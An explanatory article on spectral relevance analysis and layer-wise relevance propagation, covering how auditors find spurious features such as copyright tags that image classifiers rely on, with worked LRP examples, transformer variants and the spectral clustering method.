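# Spectral relevance analysis: finding which image features a classifier relies on

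## Why auditors look at what an image classifier uses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) described an image classifier that had learned to recognise many horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its dataset carried such a tag. By the usual measure of accuracy, it still classified horses well.

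Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to find faults of this kind across a whole dataset. For each of many images, a program calculates how much every pixel contributed to the classifier's answer and draws the result as a heatmap. It then groups the heatmaps by spectral clustering, which starts from the similarity between every pair of heatmaps. A person judges what the classifier is using in each group, such as the animal or the tag. The researchers call the method semi-automated. The sorting runs without supervision, but the judging needs someone who knows what should count as evidence of a horse.

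### What a test score can hide

A classifier is a trained model that assigns an image to one or more labelled classes, such as "horse" or "car". In training, an algorithm goes through many labelled images and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Nobody specifies which features identify a horse. Before training, developers usually split their images at random into a training set and a test set. They train the model only on the training set, then report its accuracy as the share of test images it labels correctly.

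Testing a classifier on images randomly held out from its dataset catches a model that has memorised its training images, but not one whose rule works only in that dataset, because a random split puts the dataset's peculiarities into both parts. If a fifth of the horse pictures in the training set have a tag, about a fifth of those in the test set do too, so a rule based on tags also scores well on the test set.

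The tag is an artefact, which is an unintended feature in the data, such as a watermark or a padded border, that a model can exploit. Its link with horses is a spurious correlation because it holds in the dataset but is not part of what the label means. Spurious correlations can also arise without an artefact. For example, cows mostly stand on grass, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that fail on a cow at the beach.

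Geirhos and colleagues also built a toy example. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with every star in the top right or bottom left of the picture and every moon in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than random guessing on pictures without it, because it had learned location and not shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures: shape, location, and a count of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three rules give the right answer on every picture generated in the original way, so a test set generated that way cannot distinguish them, however large it is. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, add that the validation images developers use to choose between versions of a model often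 share the artefact as well, so a flawed version still scores high on them.

Newer kinds of model have the same problem. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built a COVID-19 classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a model trained on a large collection of X-ray scans without task-specific labels. They combined 2,597 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, all taken before the disease existed, with 535 from a public collection that included COVID-19 cases. The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. It labelled all the older scans correctly, but its accuracy on the newer collection was 75.2%, and it labelled 40% of the scans without COVID-19 as positive. The researchers found that PubMedCLIP treated pairs of COVID-positive scans as alike because of text printed on the images.

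A breakdown by source exposed the weakness in that case, but only because the researchers knew the sources. Anyone who already suspects a particular feature can test for it. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) recounts that Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs in chest X-rays and found that certain COVID-19 classifiers performed as well as before. Suspecting the right feature in the first place is harder. The horse photographs belonged to PASCAL VOC, a public benchmark that researchers used for almost a decade before anyone noticed the tags.

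### The horse that seemed to count

Correct predictions that rely on a spurious correlation are called Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that drew crowds in Germany in the early 1900s by tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. His owner was Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled tests and published his results in 1907.

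Pfungst's *Clever Hans* describes tests in which a horse, Hans, tapped out the number on a card. Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number, and 8% of the time when nobody present knew it. When blinders kept him from seeing the questioner, he gave 2 correct answers in 35 trials, compared with 89% when he could see the questioner. He was evidently getting the answer by watching the questioner. Pfungst observed that questioners unknowingly cued Hans by bending forward slightly after asking the question, then jerking their heads up slightly when he reached the right number of taps.

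Hans's ordinary performances were like a test set that contains the artefact. The questioner knew the answer and stood in view, so another hundred such performances would have added no information. After noticing the head movement, Pfungst tested whether it was the cue. He asked Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent over until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. Twenty-six trials of this kind came out the same way. Deliberately producing a suspected cue is also the soundest way to examine a classifier.

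### One decision and a whole dataset

Pfungst found the cue by watching, and the nearest equivalent for a classifier is to compute an attribution, a set of scores for how much each input feature, such as a pixel, contributed to one output. A heatmap displays these scores as an image, using colour to show their size. SpRAy gets its heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share of it.

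Each heatmap explains the classification of a single image. This would hardly matter for a linear model, which gives a feature the same weight in every case. In an example from Lapuschkin and colleagues, a linear classifier separates iris species by sepal width for every flower, while a nonlinear one uses different combinations of width and length for different flowers. Neural networks are nonlinear, so a network may recognize a ship by the wheelhouse in one picture and by the sails or bow in another. Averaging the heatmaps of many ships yields little more than a bright patch in the middle of the frame.

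Researchers distinguish local explanation, which concerns a single decision, from global explanation, which describes how a model behaves in general. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, argue that the investigator's expectations limit both. They say global methods measure a model's response to a concept chosen beforehand, such as stripes, so these methods can only test a suspicion the investigator already has. Local methods can reveal something unexpected, but only if the person reading the heatmaps has the patience and knowledge of the field to notice it. Fraunhofer HHI's *Spectral Relevance Analysis*, a page from the Berlin institute where Lapuschkin worked, presents SpRAy as a way to connect the two approaches, starting with local explanations and automating much of the work of surveying them.

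Reading heatmaps is laborious for a collection like ImageNet, a standard image collection with hundreds of classes and more than a million pictures. It can also mislead auditors, because, as Delzer and Bender point out, a heatmap can look sound simply because that image lacks an artefact that the model exploits wherever it occurs.

If a fifth of the images in a class contain an artefact, ten heatmaps chosen at random will miss it about 11% of the time. If only one image in a hundred contains it, a reader needs about 300 heatmaps for a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected image, and must repeat this for every class. Even then, the reader may not notice the artefact. Lapuschkin and colleagues went through heatmaps for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes by hand and missed an artefact in the aeroplane class that SpRAy later revealed.

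Published heatmaps are weaker evidence than randomly chosen ones because someone selected them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that visual inspection invites cherry-picking, deliberate or not. They say researchers too often assume, without checking, that individual examples represent the phenomenon they illustrate and that the method reflects meaningful properties of the model. Sorting more heatmaps does nothing to establish the second assumption.

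### From a heatmap to a verdict

An auditor who moves from "these heatmaps are bright in the corner" to "this classifier recognises horses for a bad reason" takes five steps:

1. The heatmap is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually computes.
2. Similar heatmaps mark one prediction strategy, a recurring way in which the model reaches a class decision.
3. The person who inspects the group names the feature correctly.
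4. An intervention, which changes the suspected feature in the image and measures how the output changes, confirms that the output depends on it.
5. Domain knowledge shows the feature to be illegitimate for the task.

Each step can fail while the others hold, and different kinds of evidence are relevant to different steps. Tests of the heatmaps assess faithfulness. Experiments with planted artefacts mainly test the grouping, since the experimenter knows which images belong together. Studies of human readers test the naming, and experiments with edited images test whether the classifier depends on a feature. Legitimacy is a prominent concern in audits of medical and other specialised images.

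There is good reason to doubt that heatmaps faithfully show what a classifier uses. Leavitt and Morcos review work by Adebayo and colleagues, who found that many attribution methods produced nearly the same heatmap after they reinitialised all of a network's parameters. In many cases the heatmaps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that does not use the model. People find edges salient too, so such a heatmap looks convincing even if it carries no information about the classifier.

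Grouping heatmaps can lump different strategies together or split one strategy across several groups. The first error can happen because a heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are, but not what the model found there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that estimates age from faces. Its heatmaps for three people all centre on the eyes, yet a closer analysis linked one prediction to large irises and another to wrinkles. Heatmaps like these could end up in one group even though the features behind them differ. The second error occurred when SpRAy split the horse pictures with tags into two clusters, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones, although the model used the same strategy for both.

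Naming the feature is uncertain because a heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are, but not what about them mattered. For a picture of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, Achtibat and colleagues show a heatmap that picks out the black eye and the red stripe on the head. The heatmap does not show whether colour or shape mattered, so the reader has to guess. Leavitt and Morcos compare this to a Rorschach test. Researchers have seldom measured how well people interpret such explanations. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, identified 18,254 papers with keywords on explainability and interpretability and found that 128 of them, or 0.7%, included some form of human study.

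A good intervention can make up for weak earlier evidence. When Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse", so it doesn't matter much how anyone came to suspect the tag. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) accordingly treats heatmaps as a source of hypotheses. The researchers studied programs that play Atari games, including Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. One heatmap was bright over a gap in the wall, which fits the common idea that the program had learned to aim at such gaps. When the researchers mirrored the wall, the bright pattern did not reappear over the gap in its new position. They also collected 46 claims about game-playing programs from papers that used such heatmaps, and found that 3 came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

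Interventions also have flaws. Atrey and colleagues warn that blurring or masking pixels creates images that the game could never have produced, and a model's response to such an image may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Interventions also require a suspicious group to edit and test. If no group looks suspicious, the auditor's reassurance depends entirely on how faithful the explanations are and how well they were grouped and named.

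Even when a classifier does rely on a feature, whether that is a fault depends on the task, and Anders and colleagues note that the answer often depends on expectations and expert knowledge. Using a copyright tag to recognize horses is clearly a fault. Another group that SpRAy found among the horse pictures is harder to judge. In those pictures, the classifier relied on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of equestrian sport. Hurdles are not part of a horse, but they also appear with horses outside the dataset, and a person might sensibly use them to interpret a blurred photograph.

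Some cases in medicine are harder to judge. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image. It did reasonably well by using each hospital's pneumonia rate, but much worse on scans from new hospitals. The local pneumonia rate is real information about a patient's risk, so someone has to know the scan is meant to examine the lungs to see that the detector shouldn't rely on it.

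## How layer-wise relevance propagation produces a heatmap

People need a heatmap to identify a feature before they can judge whether it is legitimate. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP, the method that produces SpRAy's heatmaps, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They wanted to write a classifier's output for one image as a sum of one term per pixel, called the pixel's relevance.

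### Dividing the output among the pixels

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by learned weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. The usual function is ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Pixel values enter at the bottom of the network, and a score for each class comes out at the top.

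LRP works through the same network in the other direction. It starts with the score of one class and divides it among the neurons one layer down, in proportion to how much each contributed. It then divides each neuron's relevance among that neuron's own inputs, and so on down to the pixels. Write aⱼ for the activation of neuron j, and wⱼₖ for the weight on its connection to neuron k in the layer above. The contribution of j to k is zⱼₖ = aⱼ · wⱼₖ, and the relevance of j is:

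Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ) · Rₖ

The fraction is j's share of k's total input. The outer sum adds up the relevance j gets from all the neurons it feeds, so a neuron is relevant if it contributes to other relevant neurons.

The shares of any one neuron's inputs add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer and the pixel scores sum to the output. Anders and colleagues compare this conservation property to Kirchhoff's law that as much current leaves a junction in a circuit as enters it. In real networks the sum is only approximate, partly because some relevance goes to the biases rather than to any pixel. Conservation also lets an auditor add up the relevance of a region, such as one corner of the picture, and treat the total as that region's part of the score.

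In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues start from the score of the predicted class, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. If the prediction is wrong, an auditor can start from the correct class instead to see what evidence the network detected for it. A heatmap takes about as much computation as one backward pass through the network. Samek and colleagues give the speed as hundreds of heatmaps per second on graphics processors, which makes it practical to compute one for every image in a large dataset.

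### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, two hidden neurons and no biases:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3
- h₂ = ReLU(2·x₁ − 0.5·x₂) = 1
- output = h₁ + 2·h₂ = 5

h₁ contributed 3 of the output's 5 and h₂ contributed 2, so those are their relevances. In h₁, x₁ contributed 1 and x₂ contributed 2. These add up to h₁'s relevance of 3, so the inputs receive those same amounts. In h₂, x₁ contributed 2 and x₂ contributed −1, for a total of 1. Since h₂ has a relevance of 2, x₁ receives (2/1)·2 = 4 and x₂ receives (−1/1)·2 = −2. In total, x₁ receives 1 + 4 = 5 and x₂ receives 2 − 2 = 0.

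Now suppose only positive contributions count. Nothing changes at h₁. At h₂, only x₁ contributed positively, so it receives all 2 units of relevance. The final scores are 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.

Both pairs of scores sum to 5, but one gives x₂ no relevance and the other attributes 40% of the output to it. Conservation alone doesn't determine which is right. Bach and colleagues acknowledged this from the start by defining LRP as a set of constraints that many different algorithms can satisfy. They also give a conserving rule that is nearly useless because it gives every input the same sign as the output, so no feature of an image can count against the classifier's answer.

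### Choosing a rule

The basic rule also produces very large shares when a neuron's contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron receives contributions of 2 and −1.99, its total is 0.01, and dividing by that total gives shares of 200 and −199. In a deep network, many such shares make the heatmap noisy. Researchers have therefore proposed other ways to divide the relevance. The last column of the table shows how much relevance each rule gives x₁ and x₂ when applied between the hidden neurons and the inputs of the worked network.

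| Rule | Input j's share of neuron k's relevance | Purpose | x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | zⱼₖ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ | Simple functions, such as the very top layers | 5, 0 |
| ε (here ε = 1) | zⱼₖ / (Σᵢ zᵢₖ ± ε), with the sign of the total | Stops small totals from producing huge shares | 2.75, 0.5 |
| αβ (here α = 1, β = 0) | α · (positive part of zⱼₖ / sum of positive parts) + β · (negative part of zⱼₖ / sum of negative parts) | Sets the balance between evidence for and against | 3, 2 |
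| γ (here γ = 1) | The basic share, after multiplying positive weights by 1 + γ | Favours positive contributions without discarding negative ones | 3.67, 1.33 |
| Flat | 1 / number of inputs | Spreads relevance evenly over an area | 2.5, 2.5 |
| w² | wⱼₖ² / Σᵢ wᵢₖ² | First layer, where an input of zero may still matter | 3.38, 1.62 |

Of the rules in the table, only the ε rule loses relevance in this example. Its two scores sum to 3.25, and the stabilising term ε absorbs the rest. Samek and colleagues recommend it for layers near the output, where losing some relevance filters out weak or contradictory evidence. For the lower convolutional layers, they prefer the γ or αβ rule, because these layers apply the same small filter across the whole image, which makes the effect of each pixel hard to isolate. Raising γ moves the scores from those of the basic rule towards those of the positive-only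 rule.

The classifier that relied on copyright tags, which is not a neural network, summarises small patches of the image as local descriptors, combines these into a long list of statistics called a Fisher vector, and scores the list with a linear model. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the basic rule for the linear model and the ε rule for the step that builds the Fisher vector. No weights link a descriptor to individual pixels, so they used the flat rule to spread each descriptor's relevance over its patch, which makes these heatmaps coarse.

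For the neural network they compared with it, Lapuschkin and colleagues used the αβ rule throughout, with α = 2 and β = −1. Where a neuron receives contributions of both signs, this setting divides twice the neuron's relevance among the positive contributions and minus one times its relevance among the negative ones, so the total is unchanged. In later work on ImageNet, Anders and colleagues used ε near the output, γ in the middle and, near the input, a rule called zᴮ, which accounts for the lowest and highest possible pixel values. Heatmaps from these three sets of rules can differ in grain and sharpness for reasons unrelated to what the models learned.

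Deep Taylor decomposition provides a theory behind some of these choices. It explains a neuron's relevance by comparing the neuron's actual inputs with a reference point, using a Taylor expansion (a straight-line approximation of a function near a chosen point). Expanding an entire deep network at once gives poor results, but expanding a single ReLU neuron is easy because it is exactly linear wherever it is active. Different reference points lead to different rules. The basic rule corresponds to a reference with all inputs at zero, which is far from the real data, and Samek and colleagues attribute the rule's noise to that distance. The ε and γ rules correspond to closer references.

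This gives researchers a reason to prefer one rule to another, though mostly by replacing the choice of a rule with the choice of a reference point. Samek and colleagues say the theory does not cover the flat rule, or the αβ rule unless α = 1 and β = 0. Lapuschkin and colleagues had used both the flat rule and the αβ rule with α = 2. If the task has an objective measure of explanation quality, Samek and colleagues suggest trying several combinations and keeping the best.

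LRP results can even depend on how a programmer implemented the network. In *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*, Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021) present Zennit, a software package for LRP. They explain that some rules work properly on consecutive linear layers only after the software merges those layers into one, even though merging does not change the function the network computes.

### Relevance is not sensitivity

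An older way to draw a heatmap uses the gradient, or sensitivity, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. In the worked network the gradient is 5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which matches the basic relevances only because x₁ equals 1. If both inputs double, the output doubles to 10 and the relevances become 10 and 0, but the gradient stays at 5 and 0. In a linear model the gradient is the list of weights, so it is the same for every image, whether or not a feature is present. Relevance multiplies each weight by the feature's value in that image.

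Lapuschkin and colleagues compared LRP heatmaps with gradient maps on networks learning to play the Atari game Breakout. They trained six networks, saved each one at 200 stages of training, and computed heatmaps for the same frames at every stage. In the LRP heatmaps, relevance was concentrated first on the ball, then on the paddle, and after about 40 to 50 stages on the tunnels that players dig through the sides of the brick wall. The gradient maps were brightest around the ball instead of on it. They marked where a ball would have changed the network's output score most and showed nothing on the tunnels at any stage.

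Relevance is the better quantity for finding out what a decision was based on. But the researchers already knew from the networks' play that they dug tunnels, so they could tell which heatmaps fitted the behaviour. An auditor looking for an unknown artefact cannot check heatmaps this way, and later tests raise doubts about how faithful many heatmaps are, including some from LRP.

Negative relevance marks what the model treats as evidence against the class. Bach and colleagues give the example of a handwritten "1", where a horizontal bar at the top would be evidence for a "7". The absence of that bar is evidence for a "1", so blank paper can also have relevance. In one of their aeroplane classifiers, the tail consistently received negative scores, while blue sky seemed to help. A tail is not evidence against an aeroplane, so the negative scores reflect a peculiarity of that classifier, the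 kind an audit should find.

However, the sign of the relevance depends on the rule. With α = 1 and β = 0, a heatmap for a positive class score never contains negative relevance, so its absence doesn't show that no input counted against the class. A score of zero is also ambiguous. Under the basic rule, x₂ scored zero because +2 through one neuron cancelled −2 through the other, but an input that the network never used would also score zero.

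### What one number per pixel leaves out

As with the picture of the northern flicker, a reader cannot tell from a heatmap whether colour, texture or shape mattered. Some of this information is lost at the last step, because programs usually add the relevances of a pixel's red, green and blue inputs into one score. Anders and colleagues kept the three separate in an experiment where the artefact was the colour of a digit. That preserves some information about colour, but the scores still don't show whether the network responded to an outline or a surface pattern.

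A single score for each input also doesn't show how inputs interact. In the worked network, setting x₂ to zero leaves the output at 5, because the gain through h₂ offsets the loss through h₁. But if x₁ is already zero, setting x₂ to zero takes the output from 2 to 0. Removing x₂ therefore lowers the output by either 0 or 2, depending on x₁, and the basic and positive-only rules each give one of these numbers. Samek and colleagues mention a purer case, the function x · y, in which the two inputs matter only jointly. A classifier that output "horse" only when it detected both a tag and grass might produce heatmaps that were bright on both, but the heatmaps would not show that it needed the two together.

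Many programs code black as zero, so any rule that multiplies by the pixel's value gives black pixels no relevance, even if the model responds to darkness. A black border could therefore influence a classifier without showing up in the heatmap. Lapuschkin and colleagues had this problem with Atari games, which have black backgrounds, and used the w² rule in the lowest layer to avoid it. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), a study of how a model recognises individual animals, measures each pixel relative to the image's average colour instead of black.

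### Heatmaps from other methods

SpRAy can use attribution methods other than LRP. Anders and colleagues give an algorithm for the extended version that accepts any attribution method, and they name LRP only as an example. Their software includes two gradient-based alternatives. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference image, often a black one, to the real image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. For the worked network, it gives 5 and 0 when the reference is all zeros. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of the image.

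Grad-CAM, another popular method, takes the feature maps of a late layer, which record where in the image each learned pattern occurs, and uses gradients to weight them for the class in question. Its heatmaps are usually coarse because late layers have few positions, so a small tag could blur into the grass around it. The clustering can only separate images whose heatmaps differ, so it misses distinctions that the chosen method leaves out. Two auditors who use different methods on the same classifier may well find different groups.

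### Adapting LRP to transformers

Lapuschkin and colleagues worked with a Fisher vector model and convolutional networks. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. A step called attention then updates each token with a weighted mix of information from the others. The network calculates the weights by comparing tokens, and a function called softmax makes the weights add up to 1.

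This creates a difficulty for LRP because attention multiplies a weight by the information it applies to (the "value"), and both depend on the image. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 to give 2, LRP needs a rule for how much of the 2 to attribute to each. Researchers had faced the same problem with LSTMs, an older kind of network for text and other sequences, where "gates" multiply signals. Samek and colleagues describe three rules that conserve total relevance: give all of it to the signal, split it equally, or split it in proportion to the two numbers. In the comparisons they report on standard LSTMs, giving all of it to the signal worked clearly best.

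*Playing the network backward* (2026) compares the two main approaches for transformers. Conservative propagation (CP-LRP, 2022) treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. It also treats as constants the mean and variance that layer normalisation, a rescaling step, computes for each token. AttnLRP (2024) divides the relevance between the weights and the values, then traces the weights' share back to the comparisons that produced them. In the example, CP-LRP assigns a relevance of 2 to the value, while AttnLRP assigns 1 to the value and 1 to the weight.

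According to *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), AttnLRP first splits relevance between weights and values, then propagates it through the softmax, then splits it again between the two sides of each comparison. AttnLRP is therefore meant to explain why the model attended to one patch and not another, which CP-LRP leaves out by design. The extra steps also create more places where relevance can leak. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* chose CP-LRP for DINOv3, a recent vision transformer, because it conserved relevance substantially better than the full set of rules did.

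Some relevance also belongs to a patch's position. A transformer doesn't otherwise represent where a patch sits, so its designers add a positional encoding. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier versions of LRP for transformers ignored these encodings and so violated conservation. Its rules assign relevance to pairs of a token and its position. This could matter for artefacts such as copyright tags, which tend to appear in the same corner, because their location may be part of the evidence for the class.

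Other recent work tries to avoid deriving new rules for every new design. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the record of operations that machine-learning software already keeps to compute gradients. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) sorts the operations in current vision transformers into four types: linear maps, products of two image-dependent quantities, normalisation or gating, and rearrangement. Each type gets one conserving rule. Models that mix tokens in a fundamentally different way, such as state-space models, would need a fifth.

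Nishankar and colleagues also show that LRP can fail badly without anyone noticing. They studied five transformers that reduce the image's resolution in stages, and applied AttnLRP with plain gradients wherever it had no rule. Deep in these networks, relevance either collapsed to exactly zero or grew to several times its proper size. The heatmaps still picked out the object in the picture, because a map whose scores sum to zero still has a brightest point. The Pointing Game, a common test of heatmaps, checks only whether that point lies on the object. On datasets of large, centred objects, a bright spot fixed in the middle of every heatmap gets a near-perfect score. A minimum check before clustering such a model's heatmaps with SpRAy is to compare the sum of each heatmap with the output score.

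## How spectral relevance analysis groups heatmaps

SpRAy clusters the heatmaps of one class without information about what the images show. Lapuschkin and colleagues first shrink the heatmaps to the same small size. After clustering, they use numbers from the clustering to choose which groups a person should inspect. They also plot each class as a scatter of points, but treat this step as optional.

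Each of the 20 PASCAL VOC classes was analysed separately, so all the heatmaps compared with one another explain the same output, such as the score for "horse". This also reduces the number of comparisons. An ImageNet class of 1,300 images has 844,350 pairs of heatmaps, while all 1.3 million images together have about 845 billion.

The method groups heatmaps instead of photographs because photographs can resemble each other in ways that don't matter to the classifier. For comparison, the researchers also clustered the horse photographs, and those groups followed the colours and layout of the scenes.

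### From heatmaps to a graph

The classifier that relied on copyright tags accepts photographs of any shape, so its heatmaps come in different sizes. Lapuschkin and colleagues laid a grid of 20×20 cells over each heatmap and added up the relevance in each cell, which reduced the heatmap to 400 numbers. Because LRP roughly conserves relevance, each number is still that region's part of the class score, but positive and negative relevance in the same cell cancel out. Grids of 5×5, 10×10 and 50×50 cells gave qualitatively the same results.

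The program then measures how far apart two heatmaps r and s are by their Euclidean distance, where c runs over the cells:

distance(r, s) = √( Σ_c (r_c − s_c)² )

This distance is sensitive to the size of the class score. If two heatmaps have all their relevance in the same cell, but one image scored 5 and the other 10, the heatmaps are 5 apart. Two heatmaps with all their relevance in opposite corners are only √2 (about 1.41) apart if both images scored 1. Dividing each heatmap by its total removes this effect, and *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) includes a normalising step in its general procedure for SpRAy.

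For each heatmap, the program finds the k nearest others. Lapuschkin and colleagues set k to log(n), the natural logarithm of the number of images, which gives 8 for a class of 1,300 after rounding up. The program records the result in a table W, called the affinity matrix:

wᵢⱼ = 1 if heatmap i is among the k nearest neighbours of heatmap j, or j is among those of i; otherwise wᵢⱼ = 0

W defines a graph in which each heatmap is a point and each 1 in W links two points. W leaves out the exact distances between heatmaps, but the researchers got very similar results when they included them for linked heatmaps.

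A nearest-neighbour rule can handle both tight and loose groups. Heatmaps centred on a tag may be almost identical, while heatmaps of horses in different poses vary a lot. If the program instead linked every pair closer than some fixed distance, a distance that suited the tag heatmaps would leave most of the horse heatmaps unconnected. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) illustrates this problem with artificial data and recommends the nearest-neighbour graph as a first choice.

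The rule also sets a minimum size for a fully separate group. Every heatmap links to at least k others, so a group with no links to the rest needs at least k + 1 members. With k = 8, the heatmaps for an artefact found in only five of 1,300 pictures can't form an isolated group, however distinctive they are. They could still form a group with a few links to the others.

### Eigenvalues and the eigengap

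Finding the groups now means finding parts of the graph with many links inside them and few between them. The program adds up each heatmap's links to get its degree, dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ. It places the degrees on the diagonal of an otherwise empty matrix D and computes the graph Laplacian:

L = D − W

An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers f, one per heatmap, that L only rescales, so that Lf = λf. The factor λ is the eigenvalue. The reason for using L is that, for any list f,

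fᵀLf = ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²

The right-hand side is a penalty for giving linked heatmaps different numbers. For an eigenvector of length 1, this penalty equals the eigenvalue. The penalty is 0 when every heatmap has the same number, so the smallest eigenvalue is always 0. If the graph consists of two unconnected parts, the penalty is also 0 when the heatmaps within each part share a number, even if the two parts have different numbers, so a second eigenvalue is 0. In general, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of unconnected parts.

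Take six heatmaps, of which 1, 2 and 3 are bright on a tag and 4, 5 and 6 on a horse. Links of weight 1 join every pair within each trio, and a single link of weight 0.1 joins heatmaps 3 and 4. The Laplacian is:

```
  2    -1    -1     0     0     0
 -1     2    -1     0     0     0
 -1    -1     2.1  -0.1   0     0
  0     0    -0.1   2.1  -1    -1
  0     0     0    -1     2    -1
  0     0     0    -1    -1     2
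```

Its eigenvalues are about 0, 0.064, 3, 3, 3 and 3.14. The first two are close to zero, and the jump to the third, called an eigengap, suggests two groups. The second eigenvector is proportional to (1, 1, 0.94, −0.94, −1, −1), and the signs of its entries separate the tags from the horses.

The weights in SpRAy's own graph are all 0 or 1, so it has no links of weight 0.1. With six heatmaps, log(n) rounds up to k = 2. Heatmaps 3 and 4 are linked if, for example, heatmap 3 is closer to heatmap 4 than to heatmap 2. With that link at weight 1, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The largest jump still comes after the second eigenvalue, but it is smaller. If all six heatmaps were linked to each other, the eigenvalues would be 0 and five 6s, which indicates a single group.

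Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of the Laplacian, which divides each entry by the square root of the product of the two heatmaps' degrees:

L_sym = D^(−1/2) L D^(−1/2)

Its eigenvalues always lie between 0 and 2, which let the researchers compare classes with different numbers of images. In the example with the weak link, the eigenvalues are about 0, 0.03, 1.45, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.52. Von Luxburg advises caution with this version when some items have very low degrees, but this is less of a concern in SpRAy because every heatmap has at least k links.

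A large eigengap also suggests that the grouping is stable. Ng, Jordan and Weiss explain in *On Spectral Clustering* that if a large gap separates the first few eigenvalues from the next one, small changes in the similarities have little effect on the corresponding eigenvectors as a group. They warn against interpreting any single eigenvector, because a tiny change in the data may mix the eigenvectors differently. An auditor therefore should not treat the second eigenvector as a measure of how strongly the classifier relied on a tag.

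Eigengaps are easy to read only when the groups are distinct. Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated a demonstration by von Luxburg with numbers drawn from four bell curves centred on 2, 4, 6 and 8. When the curves had a standard deviation of 0.2, exactly four eigenvalues were zero. At 0.4, only the first was exactly zero, but the gap after the fourth was still clear. At 0.8, the curves overlapped so much that no clear gap remained. Real heatmaps can also produce more than one candidate gap. Those for the horse class had gaps after both the third and the fourth eigenvalue.

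### From eigenvectors to groups a person can inspect

To assign each heatmap to a group, the program places the first several eigenvectors side by side as columns. Each row then contains one heatmap's coordinates in a new space, called the spectral embedding. A standard algorithm, k-means, divides the rows into K clusters. It starts with K centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the clusters settle. (K, the number of clusters, is separate from k, the number of neighbours.)

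Running k-means directly on the heatmaps would work poorly for groups with elongated or curved shapes, though it would be simpler. Ng and colleagues illustrate this with points on two circles, one inside the other. K-means splits both circles when applied to the original points. In the spectral embedding, each circle becomes a tight cluster because a chain of close neighbours connects all its points. Heatmaps could form such a chain if, say, a horse's head appeared a little further to the right in each picture.

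K-means always returns as many clusters as the analyst requests, even when the data form a single shapeless cloud, so the cluster labels alone are not evidence that the classifier has several prediction strategies. Analysts often check the labels against a plot. Lapuschkin and colleagues used t-SNE, a method that arranges items on a plane so that similar ones lie close together. They based its distances on the links in W, so the plot is another view of the same graph and not an independent check on it.

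The optional t-SNE plot can matter more than the cluster labels. *Analyzing Machine Learning Classifiers and Datasets*, a guide to the SpRAy viewer ViRelAy, examines the classifier that relied on copyright tags. The k-means labels were not very informative, so the analyst looked for small, separate groups in the t-SNE plot. The analyst selected several points from one group, viewed their photographs side by side, found a copyright notice in each, and overlaid the heatmaps to see whether they highlighted the notices.

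The bright notices show that the analyst named a feature in the right place. The guide also calls them strong evidence that the classifier relies on the notices, but the program formed the group from these same heatmaps. Looking at the heatmaps again cannot show that they are faithful, so an intervention is needed to test that.

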